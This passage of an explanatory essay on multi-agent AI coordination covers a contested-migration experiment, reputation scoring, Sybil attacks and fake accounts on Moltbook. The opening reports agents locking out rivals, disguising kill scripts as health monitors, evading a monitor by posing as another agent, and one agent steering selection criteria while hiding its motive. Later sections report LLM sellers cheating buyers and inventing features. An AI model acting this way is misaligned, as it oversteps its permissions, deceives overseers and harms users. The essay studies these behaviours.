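Claims and queues work when the agents' goals are compatible and only the timing is in dispute. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the goals conflicted. Three instances of the same model ran in Claude Code on separate virtual machines, and each had to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

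All three agents were responsible for replacing the program and had the access to do so, but none had an exclusive right to it. Each quickly assumed the others were deliberately obstructing it. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its killing script a random name and disguised it as a system health monitor.

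Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. The models differed a great deal:

- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most runs settled within two hours, though in some Mythos Preview runs one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce.
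- With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, or about 118 of 120, and most settled within two hours. Some of these also began with a lockout.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful the Mythos 5 agents were, because a run counts as a truce even if one agent had first shut the others out. Anthropic concludes that stronger models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force faster.

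In many truces, the agents apologised in commit messages, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by measuring how fast the program ran in each language and agreeing to keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but that it expected to favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing them for that purpose. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their assigned tasks.

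The three users had made incompatible requests for one program, so at least two of them were going to be disappointed. The *Truce* commentary objects that two users lost what they had asked for because of a deal among agents, but the stronger objection is that the agents made the choice, using criteria the Rust agent had influenced. If agents end a truce by asking the users instead, the decision stays with people who have the authority to make it.

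Leases wouldn't have settled this conflict. With 30-minute leases on the program, the Rust agent would have held it from 10:00, the Go agent from 10:31 and the TypeScript agent after that, each undoing the previous agent's work. Agents with administrator rights could also have deleted the register. Someone had to choose one language before the work started, and the agents needed narrower permissions so that they couldn't lock each other out.

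The experiment provides little evidence of how often such conflicts occur, but better evidence of how agents behave once they are in one. Anthropic says that a behaviour it saw in real use inspired the design, but the researchers assigned the conflicting tasks and all the agents were Claude models. The *Truce* commentary adds that the researchers also gave the agents full control of the machine, and that such contradictory tasks and broad permissions rarely coincide in ordinary use.

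### Separate work and isolation

Dividing the billing program works well if the parts are separate. If A repairs the dates and C repairs the crash on empty orders, each can finish alone, and a test for each fault will show whether the repair worked. Exclusive claims then save effort and have almost no downside.

Suppose A owns the tax file, C owns the orders file, and both need to round amounts of money. The old rounding function is in a third file that neither may edit, so each agent writes its own. A rounds the tax on each item, and C rounds the tax on the whole order. A customer buys three items with 33.4 cents of tax on each. A's code adds three amounts of 33 cents to get 99 cents, while C's code rounds 100.2 cents to 100. The invoice shows two different tax totals, although the agents never overwrote each other's work and both test suites pass.

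Version control would report no conflict here, and both pull requests would merge. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinated well or that they stopped changing anything they shared. In the game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates for the second reason. The duplicate functions in Carlini's project are a milder form of the same problem.

The developer can reduce it by deciding on the shared parts before she divides the rest. She could have one agent write the rounding function first, then tell A and C to use it. She also needs a test that neither of them owns, such as one that creates a complete invoice and checks that the totals agree. When the test fails, someone must be responsible for fixing the problem and have permission to edit both files. This could be a standing role, like Carlini's agent for duplicate code. Whoever has the role shouldn't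 have to approve every change, given what happened with Cursor's integrator.

If two requests require changes to the same lines, it may be better to give both to one agent. On the harder pairs of coding tasks tested by Mediratta and colleagues, one instance given both tasks completed them both far more often than two instances working in parallel. For the rounding function, the developer would probably do best to give A the whole job and let C wait.

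## How a record of conduct becomes a reputation

Before the developer gives agent A the whole rounding job, she wants to know how good A's earlier work was. She can look this up if the harness has recorded who made each commit and how it turned out. A's reputation is what she and others infer from that record about how A will behave next.

A record helps people avoid bad agents. It may also make agents behave better, because an agent that cheats or works carelessly would lose future jobs. The argument for this has five premises:

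1. The agent keeps the same identity from one job to the next.
2. The record attributes each act to the agent that did it.
3. The record reaches the agent's future partners.
4. Those partners act on it, for instance by hiring somebody else.
5. Whoever decides how the agent behaves would lose more from a bad record than they would gain by cheating.

Persistent names and keys keep an agent's identity stable, signatures and ownership records help attribute acts to that agent, and message boards spread the record. None of these makes partners act on what they read or makes cheating unprofitable. If agents still gain by cheating, the record can help partners choose between them, but it won't deter cheating.

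### When honesty pays

Suppose the developer hires agent B out to other companies, and each job earns her v. On any job, B could cheat for a one-off gain of g, perhaps by charging for tests it never ran. If it cheats, clients find out and nobody hires it again.

A job next month is worth less to her than a job today, partly because it may never come. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. If B stays honest, its future jobs are worth

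S = δv + δ²v + δ³v + …

Multiplying S by δ gives the same series without its first term, so δS = S − δv, and therefore S = δv/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g

With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 9/0.1 = 90, so B is better off cheating only if the gain exceeds 90, nine times the value of a job. With δ = 0.5, the threshold falls to 10.

The limit also falls if clients miss some of the cheating or forgive it. If they catch B only half the time, the expected loss is 45. If they always catch B but hire it again after ten periods, the loss is 90 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 59. The loss is smaller still if B can come back under a new name.

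A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that attracts business. In its model, an agent with a higher score and a longer record handles more money, and can take a share of that money if it cheats. Suppose B pays out refunds, keeps a 5% fee and could steal the full amount in any period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, its future fees are worth 9 × 5%, or 45%, of the amount it handles in one period. Stealing is therefore more profitable than honesty whether that amount is $100 or $1 million, and would remain so unless the fee exceeded about 11%.

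A single job much larger than usual causes the same problem, because g rises and v doesn't. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who bases a payment decision directly on a reputation score may put any amount at risk, because the score doesn't limit the payment.

One remedy is a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A stake of 30 would raise B's limit from 90 to 120. But a stake also ties up money, which makes honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues note that this can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a simulated market in which GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. Sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods when only ratings restrained them, and did so less when buyers could claim a deposit from a seller who had lied.

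### An agent about to end

If B is on its last job, it has no future income to lose, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Economists call this the last-period problem, and human sellers face it too. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

The problem spreads to earlier jobs if everyone knows which job will be the last. Suppose B will do exactly 16 jobs. The client for job 16 expects B to cheat no matter how it behaved on job 15, so B gains nothing by being honest on job 15. The client for job 15 can work this out, so B has no reason to be honest on job 14 either, and so on back to the first job.

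This doesn't happen when the end is uncertain. If each job has a 10% chance of being B's last, and the developer is otherwise patient, δ is 0.9 and the limit of 90 still applies.

Agents end often, because sessions close and companies retire models. This need not matter if a developer decides how her agent behaves and the reputation belongs to her business, since she will still want clients after the agent is gone. It matters more if the model itself decides to cheat to finish today's task, because future clients may have no bearing on its goal.

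### From ratings to a score

Clients need some way to turn a list of ratings into a number. A plain average would give an agent with one good job the same perfect score as an agent with a hundred. The Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, uses this formula instead:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula in effect starts everyone with one good and one bad rating, so an agent with 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones gets 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer gets 1/2, an agent with one good job and no bad ones gets 0.67, and an agent with a hundred good jobs and no bad ones gets 0.99. The formula is named after the Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the ratings so far. The score is the average of that distribution if all rates seemed equally likely at the start.

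A long record can hide a recent change. An agent with 998 good jobs scores 0.999, and after 100 bad ones in a row it still scores 0.91. Time decay reduces this problem by giving old ratings less weight. With a half-life of three days, 8 good and 2 bad ratings count as 4 and 1 after three days, so the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.71. Without new ratings, it keeps moving back toward 0.5.

Reducing the weight of ratings as they age suits AI agents because a developer can replace an agent's model overnight. If the agent's identifier records upgrades, clients could instead discount ratings from before the latest upgrade.

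One of the cruder working systems is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and collecting ratings of them. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the standard's built-in summary of ratings is a plain average, so one extreme rating, or repeated ratings from one account, can shift an agent's score.

### Weighing the raters

The Beta formula counts every rater equally. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar and two colleagues designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more weight to raters whom others trust.

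Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others according to its experience with them. Suppose A gives 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C, B gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to C, and C gives 0.5 to each. An agent's standing is the trust it receives from each rater, multiplied by that rater's own standing:

standing of A = 0.8 × standing of B + 0.5 × standing of C

A computer can resolve this apparent circularity by starting with equal standings and repeating the calculation until the numbers settle. Here A and B end up with 5/12 each and C with 1/6. If C recommends a testing tool and the other two reject it, C's opinion counts for a sixth of the total instead of a third.

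If the members of a group trust only one another, any reputation that reaches the group stays there. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of all reputation, in every round of its calculation, to a few participants whom the designers have to choose to trust from the start.

The method also assumes that agents who do good work give honest ratings. B might write excellent tax code and still mark down its competitors unfairly. Keeping separate scores for B's work and its ratings would help.

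### Cairn and its simulated attackers

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a public service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. An agent looks up the entry for a tool, source or agent before using it and can submit a rating afterwards. In Claude Code, a small model can do the rating automatically by grading an excerpt of each tool's output.

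A rating runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. It also has a weight, normally 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. Cairn adds these ratings up as a Beta score with a three-day half-life. It then computes a confidence, c, from the total weight n that remains after decay:

c = n / (n + 3)

published score = c × Beta score + (1 − c) × 0.5

For 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones, all new and with full weight, c is 10/13 and the published score is 0.69. One rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so a single slanderer does little harm. Cairn also reports the confidence, so a client can tell a newcomer from an agent with a long but mixed record.

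Because ratings decay so fast, the score partly measures how busy an agent is. By my calculation, an agent that does one flawless job a day levels off at about 0.72, while one that does ten a day reaches about 0.95. Bad ratings fade just as quickly, which weakens deterrence, as forgiving clients do. The short half-life makes more sense for a web service that breaks and gets repaired than for an agent that cheats on purpose.

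Chard and colleagues tested the scoring with simulated agents that asked one another questions and rated the answers. Besides honest agents and some that made random mistakes, there were four kinds of attacker:

- liars, which always answered wrongly but rated others truthfully;
- slanderers, which answered wrongly and gave everyone else a 0;
- colluders, which gave correct answers and top ratings only to each other;
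- camouflaged agents, which answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly.

Agents that made random mistakes received scores within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average, and the system caught 95% of the camouflaged agents before the simulation ended. Slander had almost no effect while slanderers were a clear minority, but as they approached half the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Detection of colluders also collapsed once they were in the majority. These failures are a serious weakness wherever one party can easily create many raters.

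How agents used the scores also made a large difference. When they picked partners at random, Cairn identified the liars perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00 (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed liars and false accusations). When agents dealt only with partners above a minimum score and confidence, F1 dropped to 0.07, because poorly rated agents got no more work and so no more ratings. This rule still keeps many liars out of work, which may be enough for clients, but an honest agent with an unlucky start may never get the chance to recover. Choosing partners with a probability proportional to their scores kept F1 at 0.94.

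All these agents followed fixed rules and knew at once whether an answer was right, whereas real clients often don't. Real clients may also miss an existing warning. Cairn lets agents search for a tool by describing a task. In a test on its real records, the first five results included the tool an agent had actually used 65% of the time, but 34% of the time for tools with mostly bad ratings, because reports of failure resemble the task description less closely than reports of success. An agent should therefore look up a tool by name before using it, even if a search turns up no complaints.

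### Helping those who help others

A reputation can also work without a central score. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In their "image scoring" model, a person gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, and others help only those with a high enough score. Agent A might review agent C's code because C has reviewed agent B's, even if C will never review anything for A.

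*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which agents take turns to give and receive help and never meet the same partner twice. When one agent helps another, the giver loses c and the receiver gains b. If everyone refuses to help an agent that has refused others, an agent that gives up c now gets b on its next turn, which is worth δb today. Cooperation can therefore last if δ ≥ c/b. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 5, δ needs to be only 0.2. Everyone refusing is also stable, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation.

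Image scoring penalizes even justified refusals. If A refuses to review code for C because C never helps anyone, A still loses a point. Later rules fix this by also considering whom A refused, but observers then need to know C's record as well as A's.

Zhu and colleagues told eight language models to pursue their own interest and had them play this game without a known last round. When agents had information only about their own encounters, six of the models never helped, and the other two helped in 8% and 36% of rounds. The researchers then let each receiver post a public message about the giver, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%. When the last round was known, the reasoning models mostly did not help even with these messages, as the theory predicts, though some chat models still cooperated.

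The messages were not always true, and in one test two attackers refused to help anyone, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most of the models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 worked much worse unless the agents had agreed which number meant good.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly large differences from an earlier experiment. It introduced RepuNet, a system in which agents write a short assessment of each partner, add a number from −1 to 1, and decide whether to deal with that partner again. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini played three games, five times each. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds.

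| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Keeping an investment deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little here, perhaps because about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was praise. In that game, agents that others talked about more had better reputations. Such a system would give an agent little warning about a cheat it hadn't yet met.

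The effect of reputation is large, but its cause is less clear. Agents with RepuNet could drop bad partners, but the software also prompted them to describe their own reputation after each encounter. That prompt may have encouraged good behaviour even without any punishment for bad behaviour. The agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

### Whether agents act on the record

Agents can have the information they need to avoid a cheat and fail to use it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets with four sellers and four buyers over 16 rounds. Buyers didn't know whether they had a big problem or a small one, so a seller could charge for the expensive treatment and provide the cheap one, which doesn't solve a big problem. In half the markets, buyers could recognise each seller from earlier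 rounds.

Sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned to cheat almost every time, whether or not buyers could recognise them. Buyers kept coming back as long as prices were low. Buyers earned a combined $55 over the whole game when they could recognise the sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They could have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition helped, raising buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

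The game was a hard setting for reputation because everyone knew it had 16 rounds and buyers couldn't see how sellers had treated other buyers. But a buyer who has lost money to the same seller several times can decide to go elsewhere without a public score.

Sellers can also overlook the record. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace where complaints lowered a seller's star rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. The falling rating alone hardly changed how often sellers invented product features.

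Behaviour changed when the software added a short note after each fall, telling the seller to watch its rating and sales and reconsider anything that might have reduced them. With the lesson kept in memory, the share of invented features dropped by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general note added at the same points had almost no effect.

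Yang and colleagues call this self-interest, because sellers went on inventing features when doing so carried no penalty. The note never mentioned honesty, but it hinted that the seller's own behaviour was the problem, so some of the change may have come from following that hint. Either way, an agent is unlikely to be influenced by a penalty recorded only in a database. If the developer wants B's rating to affect how B works, the harness should add each change in the rating, and the reason for it, to B's context.

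Anthropic tested whether agents can work out which source to distrust. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict other reports, but the listener had no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

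Anthropic compared the models with one policy that averaged every report and another that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

So the strongest model can build a useful record from contradictions without being asked, at least over a dozen decisions. The test was easier than many real cases because the scouts couldn't change names and the liar didn't save its lies for the most important decisions. But a simple warning that one source might be lying could have helped the weaker models. Anthropic says that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but aren't disposed to act on this unless prompted.

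### What a score measures

Suppose agent B has done 95 date repairs well and 5 tax repairs badly. Its Beta score over all 100 jobs is 0.94, but its score for tax work alone is 1/7, or 0.14. A client who saw only the overall score would wrongly choose B for a tax repair.

An attacker can deliberately earn a good reputation on easy jobs and cheat on another kind. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, therefore propose a version of EigenTrust that covers several topics, though they have tested it only in simulation. For a similar reason, RepuNet stores the situation and the agent's role with each reputation. ERC-8004 lets raters attach tags, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* criticises it for not defining which units and ranges go with each tag, so a client may not know whether a score of 5 is out of 5 or out of 100.

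A drawback of separate scores is that each one rests on fewer ratings. If B had done no tax work, its tax score would be 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. A client could reasonably start from B's overall score and give more weight to tax ratings as they came in.

Ratings also measure raters' opinions, which may not match the quality of the work. Chard and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, grade three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent's average grade had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or with its karma, the site's reputation score (0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with low grades and 116 for those with high grades.

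Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity, which is plausible but assumes that the model's grades measure something better. A Claude Sonnet model regraded 3,306 of the comments, and its grades had a correlation of 0.85 with the originals. But the two language models may favor the same kind of comment, and the study didn't check their grades against an independent measure of who was right. The low grades also mostly reflected lazy or self-promoting comments, so a client can't use them to judge whether an agent would cheat on a job.

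Customers can also agree with each other and be wrong, and a buyer who never discovers a seller's lie has no reason to complain. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, language-model buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product 80% to nearly 100% of the time.

Some buyers also complain by mistake, which hurts honest sellers. In the marketplace simulation, a Beta score based on complaints cost honest sellers 4% of their sales. Yang and colleagues avoided this loss by ignoring complaints up to the expected rate of mistaken ones. They also penalised highly rated sellers more heavily for the remaining complaints, because they assumed buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. The method fails if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

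Rewarding raters for agreeing with the majority can make matters worse. A listener that distrusts whoever disagrees would do well against Anthropic's lying scout but badly in Anthropic's group decisions, where one agent might have the fact that should change everyone's mind. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more sceptical or more trusting would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

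Ratings are safer when they are tied to something a third party can check. *AgentValve* cites measurements showing that ratings in the ERC-8004 registries rarely include evidence that the rater ever dealt with the agent. A payment receipt would supply that evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the work was good. For the billing agents, the harness's signed record of the tests would be better, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

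Even that record can be made before a fault appears. The commit that charged customers twice passed its tests, and the fault showed up a week later. The developer should therefore be able to add a bad rating when the complaints arrive. By then, the original good rating would have lost about 80% of its weight under Cairn's three-day half-life.

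## New names, copies and fake accounts

A bad rating only hurts an agent that keeps its name. Suppose agent B has cheated several clients and has 2 good ratings and 8 bad ones, a Beta score of 0.25. The person running B can reset its score to 0.5 by closing its account and registering the same agent again with a new key, which economists call whitewashing.

Whitewashing undermines the earlier calculation of when honesty is profitable. In that example, a cheat lost future work worth 90. If a new name costs 5 and clients trust newcomers as much as anyone else, the cheat can buy a new name and carry on, losing only 5. Any cheating that brings in more than 5 is then profitable.

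Clients can restore some of the penalty by treating newcomers worse. If newcomers have to do their first four jobs unpaid, starting again costs a cheat another 90 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 31, in lost income. But honest newcomers lose this income too, because clients can't tell them from returning cheats.

### Why newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines whether a community can avoid this problem. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

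When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat by cheating it in the next period, which is enough to keep everyone honest. If players can change names freely, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. To prevent this, newcomers must always cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. If players stay for ten periods on average, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make taking a new name unattractive.

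The average payoff per period then falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

When participants stay ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and the community loses about 5% of what it could have earned. When they stay five periods on average, it loses 11%. Dues therefore reduce the community's earnings more where participants come and go quickly, as many agents do.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better if the population is large and players occasionally cheat by mistake. If players never made mistakes, they could do without dues by threatening to stop cooperating forever if anybody cheated. In practice, a single mistake would then end all cooperation. A milder version requires dues only after a period in which somebody cheated, but in a large population that is nearly every period.

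Established players gain only part of what newcomers lose. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer's payoff is 2 lower than if both had cooperated and the established player's is 1 higher, so their combined payoff falls by 1. Newcomers who stay can recover some of their losses from later arrivals, but those who leave early can't.

Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various ways. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation sends theirs first. A new coding agent could accept lower pay or do a trial period of trivial jobs. Lower pay is the better option in the model, because the client gains at least some of what the newcomer loses.

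### Twenty invented clients

A cheat can also keep its old name and use new ones to give itself good ratings. If the person running B registers 20 accounts and uses each to give B a good rating, B will have 22 good ratings and 8 bad ones, and its score will rise from 0.25 to 23/32, or 0.72. If the same accounts each gave a bad rating to an honest competitor with 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones, the competitor's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.28.

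This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer could tell that two accounts belong to different parties if it knows them only through their messages. Without outside help, the two accounts can prove this directly only by doing something together that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. He showed that such tests have serious limits:

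- An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another and create as many accounts as it likes.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, and a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker that already has five accounts can admit any number of others.
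- If the members don't test newcomers at the same time, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of five. With 30 honest members, it gets six accounts.

These results assume that no central authority checks who is behind each account. The model otherwise favors the defenders, since every message arrives and everyone can use standard cryptography. The tests can still work if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone takes the tests at once, and each account needs more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions.

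The developer of the billing program doesn't have this problem inside her own project. She started three agents and issued three keys, so she is the central authority. A public market where strangers register agents has no such authority unless it creates one or relies on an existing one. For example, a market that allows one account per internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses.

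### Scores that fake accounts can't raise

A market could accept that some of its accounts are fake and try to calculate scores that fake accounts can't improve. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can do this. A reputation function turns a record of who trusts whom into a score for each account. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust, not on the accounts' names. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

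An attacker can exploit a symmetric function, which ignores names, by building a copy of the entire network out of fake accounts. The copy has the same pattern of trust as the original, so the function must give the fake version of the most trusted agent the same score as the real one, which puts an account the attacker controls at the top of the ranking. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which states that for any symmetric function, there are networks in which even one extra account improves the attacker's rank.

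The theorem applies to a fixed snapshot of the network and doesn't cover functions that start from a particular participant's point of view. Suppose trust flows through the network like water through pipes. The developer trusts A up to 8, and A trusts D up to 3. Nobody else she trusts, directly or indirectly, has dealt with D. All her trust in D's accounts has to pass through the pipe of size 3, so she can't score any of them above 3, however many fake accounts D creates and however much they trust one another.

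Loiseau calls this the max-flow method and notes that it protects scores but not ranks. D can't raise its own score, but it may still move up in rank if the other agents' scores fall. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposes a social-network defence that also relies on trust being harder to create than accounts. EigenTrust, which favours a few participants chosen in advance, isn't symmetric either, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, though that doesn't prove it is safe.

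With this method, a market can no longer publish one score for everybody, because clients who trust different people will get different scores for D. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since an honest newcomer with no connection to anyone the client trusts scores zero.

Such results also depend on the exact definition of a successful attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that another impossibility theorem, by Seuken and Parkes, no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of how much an attacker benefits.

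### What entry costs do to honest users

The simplest defence is an entry fee, but it is hard to set one that suits everybody. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten periods on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10, while cheating once gains a player 1. Poor players feel the full cost of a fee, but rich players feel only a hundredth of it. To deter the rich, the fee must therefore be at least 100, about ten times what a poor player can expect to earn.

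Paying the fees back to all participants would reduce the average cost, but people who expected to leave soon would still lose money, and others might stay only to collect the payments. A deposit is easier on honest users because they eventually get it back, but somebody has to decide who has cheated.

A market can also charge a lower fee if each account can do only limited harm. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user, with a loss per user that doesn't grow with the size of the community. If an account cost 5 to open and could cause at most 3 in damage, an attacker would spend more than he destroyed.

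Proof of work requires a newcomer to spend computing time instead of money. The newcomer must find an input whose hash has zeros in certain places. With 20 such places, each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so finding an answer takes about a million hashes on average, while checking it takes one. Bulletin, a public message board for AI agents, requires a 20-bit puzzle for every new key. A computer that does a million hashes a second would need about one second to create a new name and about 20 seconds to create B's 20 invented clients.

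Making the puzzle harder mainly hurts people with slow machines. At 32 bits, the same computer would need over an hour per name, but an attacker with a thousand times the computing power would need about four seconds. Harper accepts this limitation in *Bulletin live*, writing that the puzzle "does not resist a funded adversary". The board also puts new keys on probation and shows their status on every post.

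According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers who propose resource tests usually aim to discourage attacks, not prevent them. Whether discouragement is enough depends on how many fake accounts an attacker needs. One kind of attack on users' anonymity in Tor, a network for anonymous communication, needs only two fake accounts.

### One device or one person per name

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that ties the name of each AI agent or robot to a physical chip. Many computers contain a security chip with a key that the manufacturer built in and certified. The registry checks the manufacturer's certificate, records the chip's fingerprint, and allows at most one identity per chip within a namespace. An attacker who wants a hundred top-ranked names in one namespace therefore needs a hundred devices.

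Drake ranks identities by the hardware behind them. Built-in security chips come first, followed by portable devices such as USB security keys, then secure enclaves and virtual chips. Agents that run only as software come last and have to build a reputation from a lower starting point. A virtual chip gives little protection against the operator of the machine it runs on, because the operator can create more virtual chips.

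If the billing agents all run on the developer's laptop, its one chip can back only one of them. She would have to buy security keys for the other two, put all three under one identity, or accept a lower rank. Honest agents on rented cloud servers would often be at a disadvantage too. A rich attacker can still buy devices, and a cheat with a ruined record needs only one more device.

Drake's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a type of document anyone can submit, and the IETF hasn't adopted it. His address in the draft is at 1id.com, a company the draft also names as an issuer of these identities, so he may have a commercial interest in the design.

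A credential tied to a verified person is harder to replace than a chip. Recent proposals call this a personhood credential, but Friedman and Resnick described a version in 2001 under the name "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An issuer gives each person a single identifier for each market or forum, without learning which one it is:

1. The developer generates a new pair of keys and disguises the public one by multiplying it by a random number. She sends it to the issuer with a signature from the key for her real identity.
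2. The issuer checks who she is and that she has never had an identifier for this market. It then signs the disguised key.
3. She removes the random number. What remains is the issuer's signature on a public key that the issuer has never seen.

If a new identifier appeared in the market just after someone applied for one, the issuer could still guess whose it was, so applicants should wait a while before using theirs. In the model, these identifiers restore full cooperation, apart from mistakes, and newcomers owe no dues. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust them for doing so.

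Honest users have to prove who they are to an issuer, which excludes anyone who lacks the right documents. They also get no second chance in that market unless its members forgive old mistakes. Everyone has to trust the issuer not to issue credentials to people who don't exist. A cheat could try to rent a credential from somebody who doesn't use the market.

A personhood credential is also tied to a person rather than to an agent. A, B and C would all come under the developer's identifier, so she couldn't escape a bad record by replacing B. Clients would still need a separate key for each agent to tell which of them does good tax work.

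### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had hardly any of these defences when it opened on 28 January 2026. One person could register hundreds of agents, with no limit on speed. The site claimed 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, an average of 88 agents per account.

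Most of the claimed agents did nothing visible. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied an archive of the site's first nine days and counted 27,269 agents, less than 2% of the number claimed. Of these, 13.7% showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity at the same times. In the largest case, 136 names posted the same message about a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in a similar dataset.

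Votes were no more reliable than accounts. A post titled "NUCLEAR WAR" received 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the archive. Registered agents that never posted may have cast some of them, but another post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code that sent 50 votes at once.

The agents also had little first-hand experience of one another. Zhang and colleagues found 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to another, but the other had ever replied back in only 4.1% of them. Almost 89% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment. Personal experience is the best protection against invented ratings, as the attackers in Zhu's cooperation game found, but few agents on Moltbook dealt with each other often enough to gain any.

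It was also unclear whether agents had written the posts. Within days, news reports described agents on the site discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and threatening humanity. Li looked at the timing of these posts to test whether people had prompted them. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes the intervals between its posts uneven.

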